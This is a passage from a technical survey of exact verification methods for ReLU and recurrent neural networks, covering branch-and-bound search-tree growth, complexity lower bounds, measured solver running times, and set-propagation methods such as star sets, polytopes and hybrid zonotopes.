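The true maximum is 0, but the relaxation allows an increase of 1/2 when both inputs are 0. The next step starts from that value and can add another 1/2. With bounds recomputed at every step, the best bound the relaxation gives is z_T ≤ T/2. This proves the property up to T = 4, but at T = 10 the bound is 5 and the solver has to split.

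Fixing the phase of y1 at one step removes the error at that step, because y1 − y2 is then never positive in either phase, as in the hand proof. Suppose the solver recomputes the bounds from the first step forward after each split. With y1 fixed at k steps, the bound is (T − k)/2 regardless of the phases chosen, because setting all inputs to 0 is compatible with both phases. The bound falls to 2 only when k reaches T − 4, so every path in a tree that splits on y1 alone has T − 4 splits, and the tree has 2^(T−4) leaves. At T = 10, the tree has 64 leaves and 127 subproblems in all. With Reluplex's looser relaxation, each unfixed step can add 1 instead of 1/2, so the same argument gives 2^(T−2) leaves, or 256 at T = 10.

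Under the same rule for recomputing bounds, splitting on z doesn't shorten the search. In the part of the tree where z is active at every step, the solver still has to fix y1 at T − 4 steps. Remembering failed combinations doesn't help either. Reluplex and a similar tool called Planet both look for sets of phases that cannot occur together so they can skip them elsewhere in the tree. Where z is always active, any such set must include the phase of y1 at T − 4 or more steps, so it rules out at most 16 of the 2^T combinations of y1's phases.

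The result is worse if the solver never updates the bounds it computes at the start. The input to z at step t then keeps its original range of −2 to t/2. Even with y1 fixed at all T steps, the triangles for z allow z_T to reach 0.4·T. At T = 10, ten splits lower the bound only from 5 to 4, and the solver must split on z as well.

Solvers can also beat this count by using the forbidden region to tighten bounds. At T = 5, a violation requires z to increase at every step. By the inequality above, this means 3·x1 + x2 < 1, so x2 − x1 is more than −1/3. The triangle for this smaller range allows an increase of only 1/4 per step, or 5/4 in total, so the solver finishes without splitting. At T = 10, a violation leaves enough slack that the range of x2 − x1 doesn't shrink before the first split.

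The table compares the two networks at T = 10.

| | Zigzag network | Toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Value is at most 1 | z is at most 2 |
| Binary variables | 10 | 20 |
| Linear pieces of the final value | 1,024 | 1 |
| Leaves of the search tree | 1 | 64 |

The number of binary variables grows linearly with T in both networks. The number of linear pieces grows exponentially only in the first network, while the search tree grows exponentially only in the second. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) cites a bound by Hanin and Rolnick on the expected number of activation regions, which is exponential in the number of inputs or the number of ReLUs, whichever is smaller. A recurrent network without inputs at each step may have few regions, because its number of free inputs stays fixed as T grows. But the second network shows that having few linear pieces doesn't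 guarantee a short search.

### How to avoid the growth in the toy network

The proof at each of the 64 leaves depends on the same fact, that y1 never exceeds y2. The solver cannot prove this fact once for the whole tree, so it repeats the proof in every branch.

One remedy is to bound z exactly at each step before going on to the next. Doing this for step 1 in the previous section showed that z is inactive there, which removes a binary variable and keeps the relaxation's error from reaching step 2. Step 2 then starts from the same position as step 1. Each step takes one split on y1 and three linear programs, one before the split and one for each of the two leaves. For T = 50, that is 150 linear programs, while the single tree would have 2^46 leaves, about 7 × 10^13.

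Another remedy is to tighten the relaxation with an extra inequality, which solvers call a cut. Since x1 is never negative, ReLU(x2 − x1) is at most x2. Adding y1 ≤ x2 at every step gives y1 − y2 ≤ −x1 ≤ 0, and the relaxation then proves z_T = 0 with no splits. This is one of the extra inequalities that Tjeng and colleagues mention, and the bounds on the variables inside s justify it. Dey and colleagues cite work by Basu and others on integer programs for which branching with cuts takes exponentially fewer subproblems than branching alone.

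Exact bounds are easy to find and use in the toy network because the state is a single number, and its range summarises everything the solver needs from earlier steps. In a network with 32 hidden units, a separate range for each unit doesn't capture the relationships between units, so bounds computed from these ranges may not be exact. Without such a summary, computing an exact bound at step t means solving a t-step verification problem, which is NP-hard in general.

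### Search trees that are provably large

Researchers in integer programming have proved exponential lower bounds for several families of problems. Dey and colleagues distinguish simple branching from general branching. Simple branching, which most commercial solvers use, fixes one variable at a time. General branching can split on any combination of variables with whole-number coefficients, such as whether x1 + x2 + x3 is at most 1 or at least 2.

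Robert Jeroslow's example from the 1970s is hard only for simple branching. In a slightly simplified form, it asks whether 0-1 variables x1, ..., xn can satisfy

x1 + x2 + ... + xn = n/2

when n is odd. They can't, because the left side is a whole number. But a solver that fixes one variable at a time finds no contradiction until it has set more than half of them to the same value, since the remaining variables can take fractional values that make up the difference. Every path has at least (n + 1)/2 splits, so the tree has at least 2^((n+1)/2) leaves. General branching needs only two: the sum is either at most (n − 1)/2 or at least (n + 1)/2, and both are impossible.

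Jeroslow's problem is not a ReLU encoding, but a small recurrent network can reproduce it. The network below is another hand calculation. It receives one number x_t in [0, 1] at each step and has four units, all starting at 0:

- p_t = ReLU(1/2 − x_t)
- q_t = ReLU(x_t − 1/2)
- c_t = ReLU(c_(t−1) + x_t)
- g_t = ReLU(g_(t−1) + p_(t−1) + q_(t−1))

For odd T, let the forbidden region consist of the states where c_T = T/2 and g_T + p_T + q_T = T/2. The sum g_T + p_T + q_T is the total distance of the inputs from 1/2, so it reaches T/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. But then c_T is a whole number and cannot equal T/2, so the network is safe.

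The triangle relaxation misses this because, while a step's phases are not fixed, p_t = (1 − x_t)/2 and q_t = x_t/2 satisfy all the inequalities for any x_t and add up to 1/2. Fractional inputs can therefore meet the second condition in the relaxation, which leaves only the first, that the inputs add up to T/2. Fixing the phase of p_t or q_t forces x_t to be 0 or 1, so the solver is again solving Jeroslow's problem with T variables.

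This tree grows exponentially with the number of steps, T, even if the solver recomputes every bound at every subproblem using the forbidden region. Until the solver has set (T − 1)/2 inputs to the same value, each remaining input can still be anything from 0 to 1 in the relaxation, so no bound improves. The tree has at least 2^((T−1)/2) leaves, which is about a million at T = 41 and about 10^15 at T = 101. The network has the same four units for every T.

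When a solver splits on single ReLU phases and uses the triangle relaxation, its search tree provably grows exponentially in T, whether or not P equals NP. But this growth comes from the method. The safety proof takes three sentences, and a solver that split on the number of active q units would need only two leaves. Commercial solvers also add cuts and simplify the problem before they branch, so they may well avoid this tree.

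Dey and colleagues prove lower bounds that also hold for general branching. Their simplest example has n variables between 0 and 1 and one inequality for each of the 2^n assignments of 0s and 1s. Each inequality excludes its assignment but keeps every point with a coordinate equal to 1/2. If a leaf's branching constraints allowed two assignments, they would also allow the point halfway between them. That point has at least one coordinate equal to 1/2, so it satisfies every inequality and the solver could not close the leaf. Each leaf can therefore allow at most one assignment, and the tree needs at least 2^n leaves.

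That result doesn't carry over directly to ReLU networks, because it relies on 2^n inequalities, while the encoding of T steps has only 4nT for its ReLUs. Dadush and Tiwari, who proved the first exponential bound for general branching, asked whether a problem with polynomially many inequalities could also need an exponentially large tree. Dey and colleagues explain that work by Fleming and others implies it can, provided the coefficients in the splits are not too large.

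*Lower bound on size of branch-and-bound trees for solving lot-sizing problem* (2021) proves an exponential lower bound for a problem that looks more like a recurrent network. In lot-sizing, a factory decides how much to produce in each period and carries unsold stock into the next. The stock's role is similar to a hidden state's, but the theorem is about production plans, not ReLUs.

### Do hard cases depend on exact weights?

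The four-unit network above and the 3-SAT constructions use carefully chosen weights, so small random changes to the weights might make these cases easy. Random noise has a similar effect on the simplex method for linear programming, which can take exponential time on specially designed problems but takes polynomial time on average once noise is added to them.

Dey and colleagues show that random noise doesn't make branch and bound efficient in general. When they add it to the coefficients of their 2^n-inequality example, the tree is still exponential with high probability. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves a result about ReLU networks themselves that covers every exact algorithm, not only branch and bound. An adversary chooses a feed-forward network with one hidden layer, and every weight and constant then receives independent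 Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^(−11), about 0.0005. If some exact verifier had polynomial expected running time on all such networks, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which most complexity theorists doubt is possible.

The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network whose largest output is one third of the number of clauses that can be true at once. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to tell formulas in which all clauses can be true at once from those in which at most 90% can. The largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3·m in the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. The noise's total effect also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level it is smaller than the margin. The chance that noise changes the correct answer is at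 most e^(−m/8).

A margin that stayed constant as the network grew would not protect it from noise. Soltanalian tested this numerically with networks of up to 128 identical blocks. When every block contributed to the margin, the network tolerated noise of about 0.0011 at any size. When only one block did, the tolerable noise fell from 0.0012 with one block to 0.0000085 with 128. Small amounts of noise could therefore break many earlier hardness constructions, including Sälzer and Lange's one-layer network with its fixed margin of 1/2, even though the problem as a whole remains hard under such noise.

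Soltanalian adds that the theorem doesn't predict how long trained networks take to verify. Froese and colleagues find that verification is also hard in another simple case, a single hidden layer whose weights are small and mostly zero.

### Counting only the unstable ReLUs

The solver doesn't need to split on stable ReLUs, so the number of unstable ones, U, is a better measure of the search's size than the total number of ReLUs. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that U unstable ReLUs allow at most 2^U activation patterns and that proving one of them stable halves this maximum.

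Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on classifiers of handwritten digits. Two of their networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but were trained differently. One had 121 unstable ReLUs on average and took 3.5 seconds per image. The other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A third network, with 48,064 ReLUs but only 312 unstable ones, took 46 seconds. All three times are far shorter than a search of 2^U cases would take. The comparison between the two matching networks isn't perfectly clean, because the slower one also had more candidate labels that the solver could not rule out in advance.

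*Clip-and-Verify* goes further and describes 2^U as a lower bound on the worst case for any exact verifier that distinguishes phases. The pattern count alone doesn't prove this, since a verifier can discard many patterns at once. The exponential time hypothesis implies that the worst case is exponential in the total number of ReLUs, which is at least U. Under that hypothesis, the worst case is therefore also exponential in U, but the base could be smaller than 2.

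Bournez and colleagues describe the complexity of verification in terms of unstable neurons as an open problem. A simple algorithm partly answers it. The algorithm goes through the ReLUs in order and keeps a list of the phase combinations that are possible so far, using linear programs to check which phases each combination allows next. Only a ReLU that can take both phases lengthens the list, so it never exceeds 2^U entries. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if U stays below a fixed limit while the rest of the problem grows, and T is written in unary.

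For a recurrent network, however, U usually grows with T. For example, two unstable ReLUs per step add up to 200 over 100 steps. Limiting the number per step does not make the problem easy in general, because the universal width-4 network of Bournez and colleagues has a fixed number of ReLUs per step and is still hard to verify as T grows, unless P equals NP. Nobody has worked out how much computation an exact method can save when the unstable ReLUs are spread over many steps of the same network, or which properties of trained networks would make that saving large.

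## How fast do running times rise with the number of steps?

Hosseini and colleagues timed three exact methods on their spacecraft-landing controller, which has two recurrent layers of 32 units. At each step, the controller receives the craft's position, its tilt and whether each leg is touching the ground, and it fires one of three engines or none. Wind makes the craft's motion uncertain. Each query is to determine whether the tilt after exactly T steps is below a given limit in every run. All three methods use the solver Gurobi and a piecewise-linear approximation of the craft's physics, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds per query.

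The table gives the times in seconds for three methods, with a tilt limit of π/30 (6 degrees). The first is the 2019 unrolling of Akintunde and colleagues, which re-encodes earlier hidden states at every step. The second is the recursive encoding of Hosseini and Lomuscio, which encodes each state once. The third adds bound propagation and adaptive splitting, which fix the phases of some ReLUs before Gurobi starts.

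| Steps | 2019 unrolling | Recursive encoding | With bound propagation and adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 195.3 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1,728.7 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | timeout | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 7 | timeout | 147.6 | 100.7 |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 9 | timeout | 776.0 | 234.8 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

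The running time of the 2019 unrolling grows by a factor of about 4.4 per step from one step to five. For the recursive encoding, the factor is about 1.8 from one step to ten. For the third method, it is about 1.5 from step four to step ten, leaving out the first three queries because bound propagation settles them without Gurobi. The growth rates for the two wider limits, π/20 and π/10, are similar.

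If these rates continued, the recursive encoding would reach the 10,000-second limit after about 13 steps and the third method after about 17. The pendulum controller mentioned earlier acts 20 times a second, so 17 steps cover less than a second of its operation. When running time grows by a factor of 1.5 with each step, ten times as much computing time allows only five or six more steps.

A few measurements from one trained network do not establish that running time grows exponentially. The recursive encoding's time grows by a factor of 1.2 between some steps and 2.3 between others. For the third method, an exponential curve through the times at steps four and ten stays within about 14% of the times in between, while a curve proportional to T^2.7 through the same two points overestimates them by up to 50%. The exponential fits better, but seven noisy measurements cannot rule out polynomial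 growth.

The measured growth is also far below the worst case. Each extra step multiplies the number of possible phase assignments by up to 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, but with the recursive encoding it usually only roughly doubles the running time. Gurobi must therefore be discarding nearly all of these assignments in large groups.

Each query covers a single step, so checking every step up to ten requires ten queries. With the third method, these take 1,082 seconds in total, 2.7 times as long as the query for step ten alone.

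### How large is the speed-up?

Hosseini and colleagues write that adaptive splitting speeds up verification by "around an order of magnitude" at larger numbers of steps, but their figures show a smaller gain. At ten steps, the third method is 3.5 times as fast as the recursive encoding for the limit π/30, and about 4 times as fast for the two wider limits. From step four to step eight, it is always less than twice as fast. The comparison is otherwise fair, because both sets of times come from the same implementation, with and without the additions.

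Speed-ups of tenfold or more appear in the early queries that bound propagation settles alone, and in the comparison with the 2019 unrolling, which takes about 170 times as long as the third method at five steps. The gain over the recursive encoding rises towards the end of the table, so it might reach tenfold in longer runs, but the experiment stops at ten steps.

One published entry for three steps is puzzling. Bound propagation alone settles the query for π/30 but not for the wider limits of π/20 and π/10, which take about 14 seconds each. But any bounds that prove the tilt is below π/30 also prove that it is below the wider limits.

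### Why violated properties can finish early

The search can stop at the first bad run, and Akintunde and colleagues' original 2019 experiments show how much time this can save. They checked whether a pendulum under their controller could tip more than a given angle to the left of vertical after n steps. They ran Gurobi on a laptop processor with 4 GB of memory. The table gives the times in seconds for their more compact unrolling, "input on demand".

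| Steps | Limit π/10 | Limit π/30 | Limit π/50 | Limit π/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.114 | 0.244 | 0.253 |
| 3 | 0.247 | 1.068 | 6.092 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 2.176 | 5.359 | 0.182 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 10.04 | 0.293 | 0.317 | 0.294 |
| 6 | 13.99 | 0.367 | 0.357 | 0.359 |
| 7 | 31.93 | 0.497 | 0.488 | 0.478 |
| 8 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.696 | 0.703 |

For the limit π/70, the solver found a violation at three steps. The controller pushes left at each step, and the pendulum ends at −0.046 radians, just past the limit of −0.045. The running time drops at three steps and stays below a second for higher numbers of steps. For the other limits, it drops at four, five and eight steps, probably because the pendulum keeps falling and passes each limit in turn.

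The time for π/10 rises from 0.06 seconds at two steps to 31.93 seconds at seven, a factor of about 3.5 per step, and then drops at eight. Akintunde and colleagues conclude that their tool "scales well with the number of steps". The short times at eight steps support this only weakly, because they probably all come from violations.

A query can be slow even when a violation exists. The other unrolling, "input on start", took between 240 and 693 seconds on the same four queries at eight steps, at least 340 times as long as input on demand. Akintunde and colleagues attribute its slowness to the larger number of variables and constraints. But its eight-step problem has only 2.2 times as many variables, so Gurobi may just have happened to find a violation much later. They also write that input on demand is faster in all cases, although input on start was faster in five of the queries with two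 or three steps.

The spacecraft times show no comparable drops. From step four on, the times for the three tilt limits stay within about a factor of two of one another. At ten steps, the recursive encoding took 1,392 seconds for π/30, 2,241 for π/20 and 1,784 for π/10. The recursive method may explain this. As Hosseini and colleagues describe it, the solver finds the largest value the system can reach and then compares it with the limit, so it has to complete the search even if the limit is violated. If this is the reason, the solver is working on nearly the same optimisation problem for all three limits, and much of the difference between their times comes from chance variation in its search.

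### Longer searches and several agents

Hosseini and colleagues also ran searches that go forward one step at a time. For the pole balanced on a cart, a search stops when it finds a violation or an inductive invariant, or after nine steps. A controller with one layer of 16 units failed for all four angle limits. Each of these four searches took less than three seconds because the violation appeared within the first two steps.

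The controller with one layer of 32 units was much harder to verify. Its queries for π/30 and π/10 were the two mentioned earlier that reached the time limit, and its query for π/20 took 7,571 seconds. Yet the search proved in 41.3 seconds that the pole always stays within π/40, which implies that it also stays within the three wider limits. The controller with two layers of 16 units has the same number of hidden units, but all its proofs were quick. Running time can therefore depend heavily on the particular network and on how the question is posed, even when the number of units and the maximum number of steps are the same.

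A newer experiment tested the property that a pendulum eventually swings up to nearly vertical, with searches covering up to 20 steps. With one layer of ten units, every search finished within minutes. With one layer of 20 units, the searches took 36 to 115 minutes. With two layers of ten units, the search for the loosest of the four requirements took about 144 minutes, and the other three timed out. Bound propagation alone could not prove any of these properties.

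The last experiment has two or four agents that try to cover the same number of landmarks without colliding. Each agent has two recurrent layers of eight units. Hosseini and colleagues checked two properties of the first agent for values of t from 0 to 9:

- It reaches a landmark within t steps and then stays at a landmark for t more.
- From each of the first t steps, it is at a landmark again within t steps.

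Reported running times grow "almost exponentially" in t. Each property combines two periods of up to t steps, so it can depend on states as late as step 2t. Raising t by one therefore extends the run by two steps, so the running time grows more slowly per step than per unit of t.

Hosseini and colleagues report that the first property holds and the second fails. These results can't both be right, because any agent that satisfies the first property also satisfies the second: the period it spends at a landmark overlaps every period in which the second property requires a visit. The two labels may have been swapped.

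### Time follows the unstable ReLUs

The number of steps affects the running time partly through the number of unstable ReLUs. The clearest measurements of how unstable ReLUs affect running time are older and come from the feed-forward digit classifiers of Tjeng and colleagues. The table adds two smaller networks to the three from the previous section and includes the number of wrong labels that the solver could rule out in advance. All figures except the total number of ReLUs are averages per image.

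| Total ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Labels ruled out in advance | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.69 |
| 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.43 |
| 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.52 |
| 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.74 |
| 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.33 |

Verifying the network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long as verifying the one with 48,064, although both had about 300 unstable ReLUs. The solver could not rule out any labels in advance for the smaller network, so the number of unstable ReLUs is not the only factor in running time. The smaller network's average time probably also understates the difficulty, because about 16% of its images reached the 1,200-second time limit.

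Of the two networks with 4,804 ReLUs, the one with 425 more unstable ReLUs took 39 times as long. If the growth were exponential, each unstable ReLU would add slightly less than 1% to the running time. The spacecraft controller has 64 ReLUs per step, so growth by a factor of 1.8 per step is also about 1% per ReLU. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the tasks differ and some of the controller's ReLUs may be stable.

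### Recurrent networks in the annual competition

The field's annual competition runs all its tools on hardware of equal cost, which makes their results easier to compare than times from separate papers, but it has so far done little with recurrent networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the network types in all 25 scored benchmarks, and none is recurrent, although three of the competing tools, α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT, support recurrent networks. Even the benchmark for predicting the remaining life of aircraft components from a series of sensor readings uses convolutional networks, which process a fixed window of readings in one pass. The overview of network types for 2026 by Ladner and colleagues lists no recurrent networks either, though it leaves out several new benchmarks.

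The competition's time limits would also restrict recurrent queries to few steps. In 2026 the main track allowed an average of 141 seconds per query. The fastest exact method needed 396 seconds for ten steps of the spacecraft controller, although on different hardware.

Exact verification can be slow even for networks without time steps. A benchmark proposed by Konstantin Kaulen in 2026 uses six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about these networks, and 2,994 were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. The share of unsolved queries ranged from 1.3% to 14.3%, depending on the network.

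Some of the competition's control problems avoid unrolling. In the benchmark "cersyve", a second network marks a set of states as safe, and the tools must prove that this set is an inductive invariant and that no state in it violates the safety constraints. The computation needed for such a proof does not depend on T.

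## Can exact set propagation avoid the branching?

The exact methods timed above give a solver one problem that covers all T steps. Set propagation instead computes the reachable sets R_1, R_2, ..., R_T one after another, then checks whether R_T intersects the forbidden region. This would need no search if one convex set could describe each R_t exactly. A linear layer maps a convex set to a convex set, but a ReLU can bend it, and the result is usually not convex.

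### Star sets

Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, represent the reachable set as a list of convex pieces called star sets. A star set has a centre c, direction vectors v_1, ..., v_m and a list of linear inequalities. It contains every point

c + a_1 v_1 + ... + a_m v_m

whose coefficients a_1, ..., a_m satisfy the inequalities. Any bounded convex set with flat sides can be written this way.

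Most of a time step is easy to compute in this form:

- Multiplying by a weight matrix changes only the centre and the directions.
- Adding the new input's contribution adds the two centres and joins the two lists of directions and inequalities. This is exact because the input does not depend on the previous state.
- Keeping only the part where a ReLU is active, or only the part where it is inactive, adds one inequality.

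A star set is empty exactly when its inequalities have no solution (*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, 2023), so a linear program can test whether it is empty.

A small example from Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, shows how the cutting works. The previous state has h1 between 0.1 and 0.2 and h2 between 1 and 1.2, and the input x lies between −1 and 1. Two ReLUs receive

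s1 = 0.1·h1 + 0.2·h2 + 0.2·x − 0.2

s2 = 0.3·h1 − 0.4·h2 − 0.1·x + 0.5.

As a star set, this has the centre (−0.2, 0.5), the directions (0.1, 0.3), (0.2, −0.4) and (0.2, −0.1), and the coefficients h1, h2 and x. Both s1 and s2 can have either sign, but the two units are never inactive together, because s1 is negative only if x is below −0.05 and s2 is negative only if x is above 0.5. The set therefore splits into three pieces instead of four. In each piece, the method sets the coordinate of any inactive unit to 0.

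### How many sets after T steps?

Each of the n ReLUs can split every star set in two at each step, so there are at most 2^(nT) sets after T steps. Tran and colleagues add p output ReLUs, which raises the limit to 2^(nT+p). Each set's description stays short because every ReLU adds at most one inequality per step.

Each star set corresponds to one activation pattern that occurs in some run, apart from pieces that touch only at a boundary. Exact propagation therefore lists every pattern that can occur, including those that branch and bound would discard in groups. In the toy network, the unit y1 cuts every set in two at every step, while z is inactive in both halves. Ten steps produce 1,024 star sets, compared with 64 leaves in the earlier search tree. All of these sets describe the same state, z = 0. Removing duplicates after each step would leave one set, but the published star-set algorithm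 does not check for them.

### Measured set counts

Tran and colleagues tested the exact method on a small speaker-recognition network with one recurrent layer. They used 25 input vectors of 40 numbers, each repeated at every time step. They asked whether changing each number by at most 0.01 at each step could change the recognised speaker at step T. The table gives the number of star sets for five of the 25 inputs.

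| Input | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 15 | T = 20 | Seconds at T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 40 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 4 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 22.43 |
| 21 | 2 | 26 | 288 | 3,194 | 161.90 |
| 24 | 3 | 34 | 377 | 4,181 | 377.53 |

Ten of the 25 inputs never needed more than one set, while five inputs took 99% of the total time at T = 20. Every run used the same network and the same size of permitted change, so the difference comes from how close each run passes to the points where ReLUs switch phase.

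The counts for input 24 are Fibonacci numbers and grow by a factor of about 1.6 per step. A single unstable ReLU that is never active twice in a row would produce such numbers, though other patterns could too. The running time grew faster, by a factor of about 1.8 per step, from 0.05 seconds at T = 5 to 377.53 seconds at T = 20, because the average time per set also increased.

Much of this work was unnecessary for a yes-or-no answer. At T = 20, all 4,181 sets for input 24 contained a counterexample, so following any one of them to the end would have settled the query. The algorithm computes every set before it checks the property, so it can describe all the input sequences that violate the property, whereas a solver that stops at the first violation finds only one.

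At T = 20, the exact star-set method was on average about ten times as fast as the 2019 unrolling of Akintunde and colleagues. That unrolling is a weak baseline, because Hosseini and Lomuscio's recursive encoding was about 110 times as fast as it after five steps of the spacecraft controller. Tran and colleagues did not time star sets against a MILP that encodes each state once.

They also found that the network was not robust for 12 of the 25 inputs at T = 20. RnnVerify, the tool of Jacoby and colleagues, had reported it robust for all 25, and still did so when Tran and colleagues raised the permitted change from 0.01 to 1. If both tools checked the same network and property, RnnVerify's reported proof must be wrong for any input with a genuine counterexample.

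### Keeping a single set

Tran and colleagues also offer a sound but incomplete version that never splits a set. For each unstable ReLU, it adds one coefficient and the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation. A single star set then contains every reachable state at each step, along with some states the network cannot reach.

The bounds for these triangles come from either linear programs or a quick estimate that uses only the separate range of each coefficient. The relaxation factor determines how many units get the quick estimate. The table shows both extremes of this factor for a network with two recurrent layers of four units, followed by five ordinary layers of 32 ReLUs and an output layer.

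| Steps | Proved with linear programs | Average seconds | Proved with quick estimates | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 of 25 | 0.07 | 22 of 25 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 25 of 25 | 4.17 | 14 of 25 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 25 of 25 | 69.82 | 13 of 25 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 21 of 25 | 509.02 | 12 of 25 | 0.43 |

The times with linear programs rise steeply, but the growth factor per step falls from 1.9 at the eleventh step to 1.4 at the twentieth. From T = 10 on, the times closely follow a curve proportional to T^7. This is consistent with the method, which needs only polynomial time because it propagates a single set whose list of coefficients grows steadily.

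Mixing the two kinds of bounds can be slower than using linear programs throughout. With quick estimates for half of the units, the same network took 114 seconds at T = 15 instead of 70, and the number of proofs fell from 25 to 17. The looser bounds probably left more ReLUs unstable, which would make each remaining linear program larger.

Across six networks, 25 inputs and every T from 2 to 20, the version with linear programs proved 2,463 of 2,850 queries and the version with quick estimates proved 1,978. The quick estimates therefore failed to prove at least 485 queries that can be proved. Some of the other unproved queries may concern networks that are unsafe.

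### Polytopes over 110 steps

Zhang and colleagues studied a network with only seven state units but 110 time steps. It imitates an experiment in which people judge whether moving dots drift left or right. One property required the network to choose correctly whenever all the evidence in the middle 50 steps points the same way and its strength stays within a given range.

Their method stores each piece of the reachable set as a polytope, recording both its corners and the inequalities that define its flat sides, or facets. At each step, a MILP solver lists the phase combinations that can occur within a polytope, at most 2^7 = 128, and the method separately maps the part of the polytope where each combination occurs. It therefore still branches, but in many small problems that each cover one step.

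Zhang and colleagues added two ways to limit the number of polytopes. Once there are more than 50 polytopes, the first replaces groups of neighbouring ones with their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. If a hull's later states might violate the property, the method returns to the exact polytopes inside it and propagates those. The second looks for an inductive invariant by enlarging a polytope until no state inside it can leave in one more step of the network. If the enlarged polytope is safe, the method doesn't need to propagate it through further steps with the same input limits.

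The table shows how many queries each method solved within 100 minutes. NNV is the verification tool that contains the star-set methods. Interval bounds alone could settle the "simple" queries. The evidence from the other two groups points in different directions.

| Method | Simple (19) | Positive (8) | Negative (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytopes | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| Polytopes with convex hulls | 19 | 7 | 0 |
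| Polytopes with invariants | 19 | 8 | 0 |
| Exact star sets (NNV) | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| Approximate star sets (NNV) | 19 | 3 | 3 |

In the positive group, the number of polytopes grew too fast, and invariants helped most by removing the need to follow many of the polytopes. In the negative group, the polytopes became too complicated, with about 100,000 facets within 15 steps. Star sets solved these three queries in half a second on average because they keep the coefficients of earlier inputs and never compute the facets. But this representation makes it harder to test whether one set contains another, which the search for invariants requires.

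On a harder property, however, exact star sets solved 29 of 48 queries, while the invariant method solved 23.

These results do not mean that 110 steps are manageable in general. Zhang and colleagues trained the network to be easy to verify, and its inputs follow only three modes, one of which is constant and can be computed in advance.

### Many polytopes in one object

A hybrid zonotope can describe exponentially many convex pieces without listing them. An ordinary zonotope consists of all points

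c + ξ_1 g_1 + ... + ξ_m g_m

where each factor ξ_i can be any number from −1 to 1. A hybrid zonotope also has binary factors, which can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that link the factors. Each choice of the binary factors leaves one convex piece, which may be empty.

For example, if b_1 and b_2 are binary factors and ξ is an ordinary one, the expression

2·b_1 + 4·b_2 + ξ

describes the four intervals [−7, −5], [−3, −1], [1, 3] and [5, 7]. Continuing with 8·b_3, 16·b_4 and so on up to ten binary factors gives 1,024 separate intervals in a formula with 11 terms. A ReLU's graph has two straight pieces, so one binary factor can select between them. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) uses this idea to describe whole feed-forward networks exactly.

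*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies hybrid zonotopes to a recurrent controller connected to a recurrent model of the system it controls. Only the starting state is uncertain. The controller's memory and its latest observation both depend on that state, so adding their sets as if they were independent would include combinations that never occur. Zhang and Xu avoid this by writing both quantities in terms of the same factors.

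The method produces a set of pairs (x_1, x_t), where x_1 is a starting state and x_t is the state it leads to at step t. Restricting x_1 to the permitted starting states gives the reachable set. Restricting x_t in the same set of pairs to the forbidden region gives all the starting states that lead there.

The method keeps the factors from every earlier step in the description, although it does not build an unrolled feed-forward network. Each unstable ReLU adds one binary factor, four continuous factors and three equations. The description therefore has as many binary factors as there are binary variables in a MILP that encodes each state once and uses the same bounds.

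Zhang and Xu's main example is a pair of carts connected by springs and dampers. A network with four memory units models the carts, and one with eight controls them. The sets for steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 need 3, 5, 6 and 9 binary factors. By step 5, the 12 hidden units have run four times, and the bounds have fixed most of the resulting 48 phases. The nine binary factors allow at most 512 convex pieces. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the example covers only 0.4 seconds of motion.

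### The cost moves to the final check

With hybrid zonotopes, checking whether the reachable set intersects the forbidden region requires solving a MILP to find out whether any choice of the binary factors satisfies all the equations. Checking steps 2 to T requires T − 1 MILPs. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022), an earlier paper on feed-forward controllers, also reduces an exact safety check to a MILP.

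Faster algebra on hybrid zonotopes cannot remove the need for branching in general. Constructing the set takes polynomial time when T is written in unary, because each ReLU adds a fixed number of factors and equations and the bounds are quick to compute. If the final check also took polynomial time, so would bounded verification, and P would equal NP. With star sets, checking each set requires only a linear program, but there can be exponentially many sets.

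### A limit on the binary factors

Zhang and Xu let the user choose the maximum number of binary factors, N_b. They rank all unstable ReLUs, across all layers and time steps, by the area of their triangle relaxations. For input bounds l and u, the area is −l·u/2, so bounds of −1 and 1 give 1/2 and bounds of −10 and 10 give 50. The N_b units with the largest areas keep their binary factors. The factors of the other units can take any value from −1 to 1, which gives the triangle relaxation.

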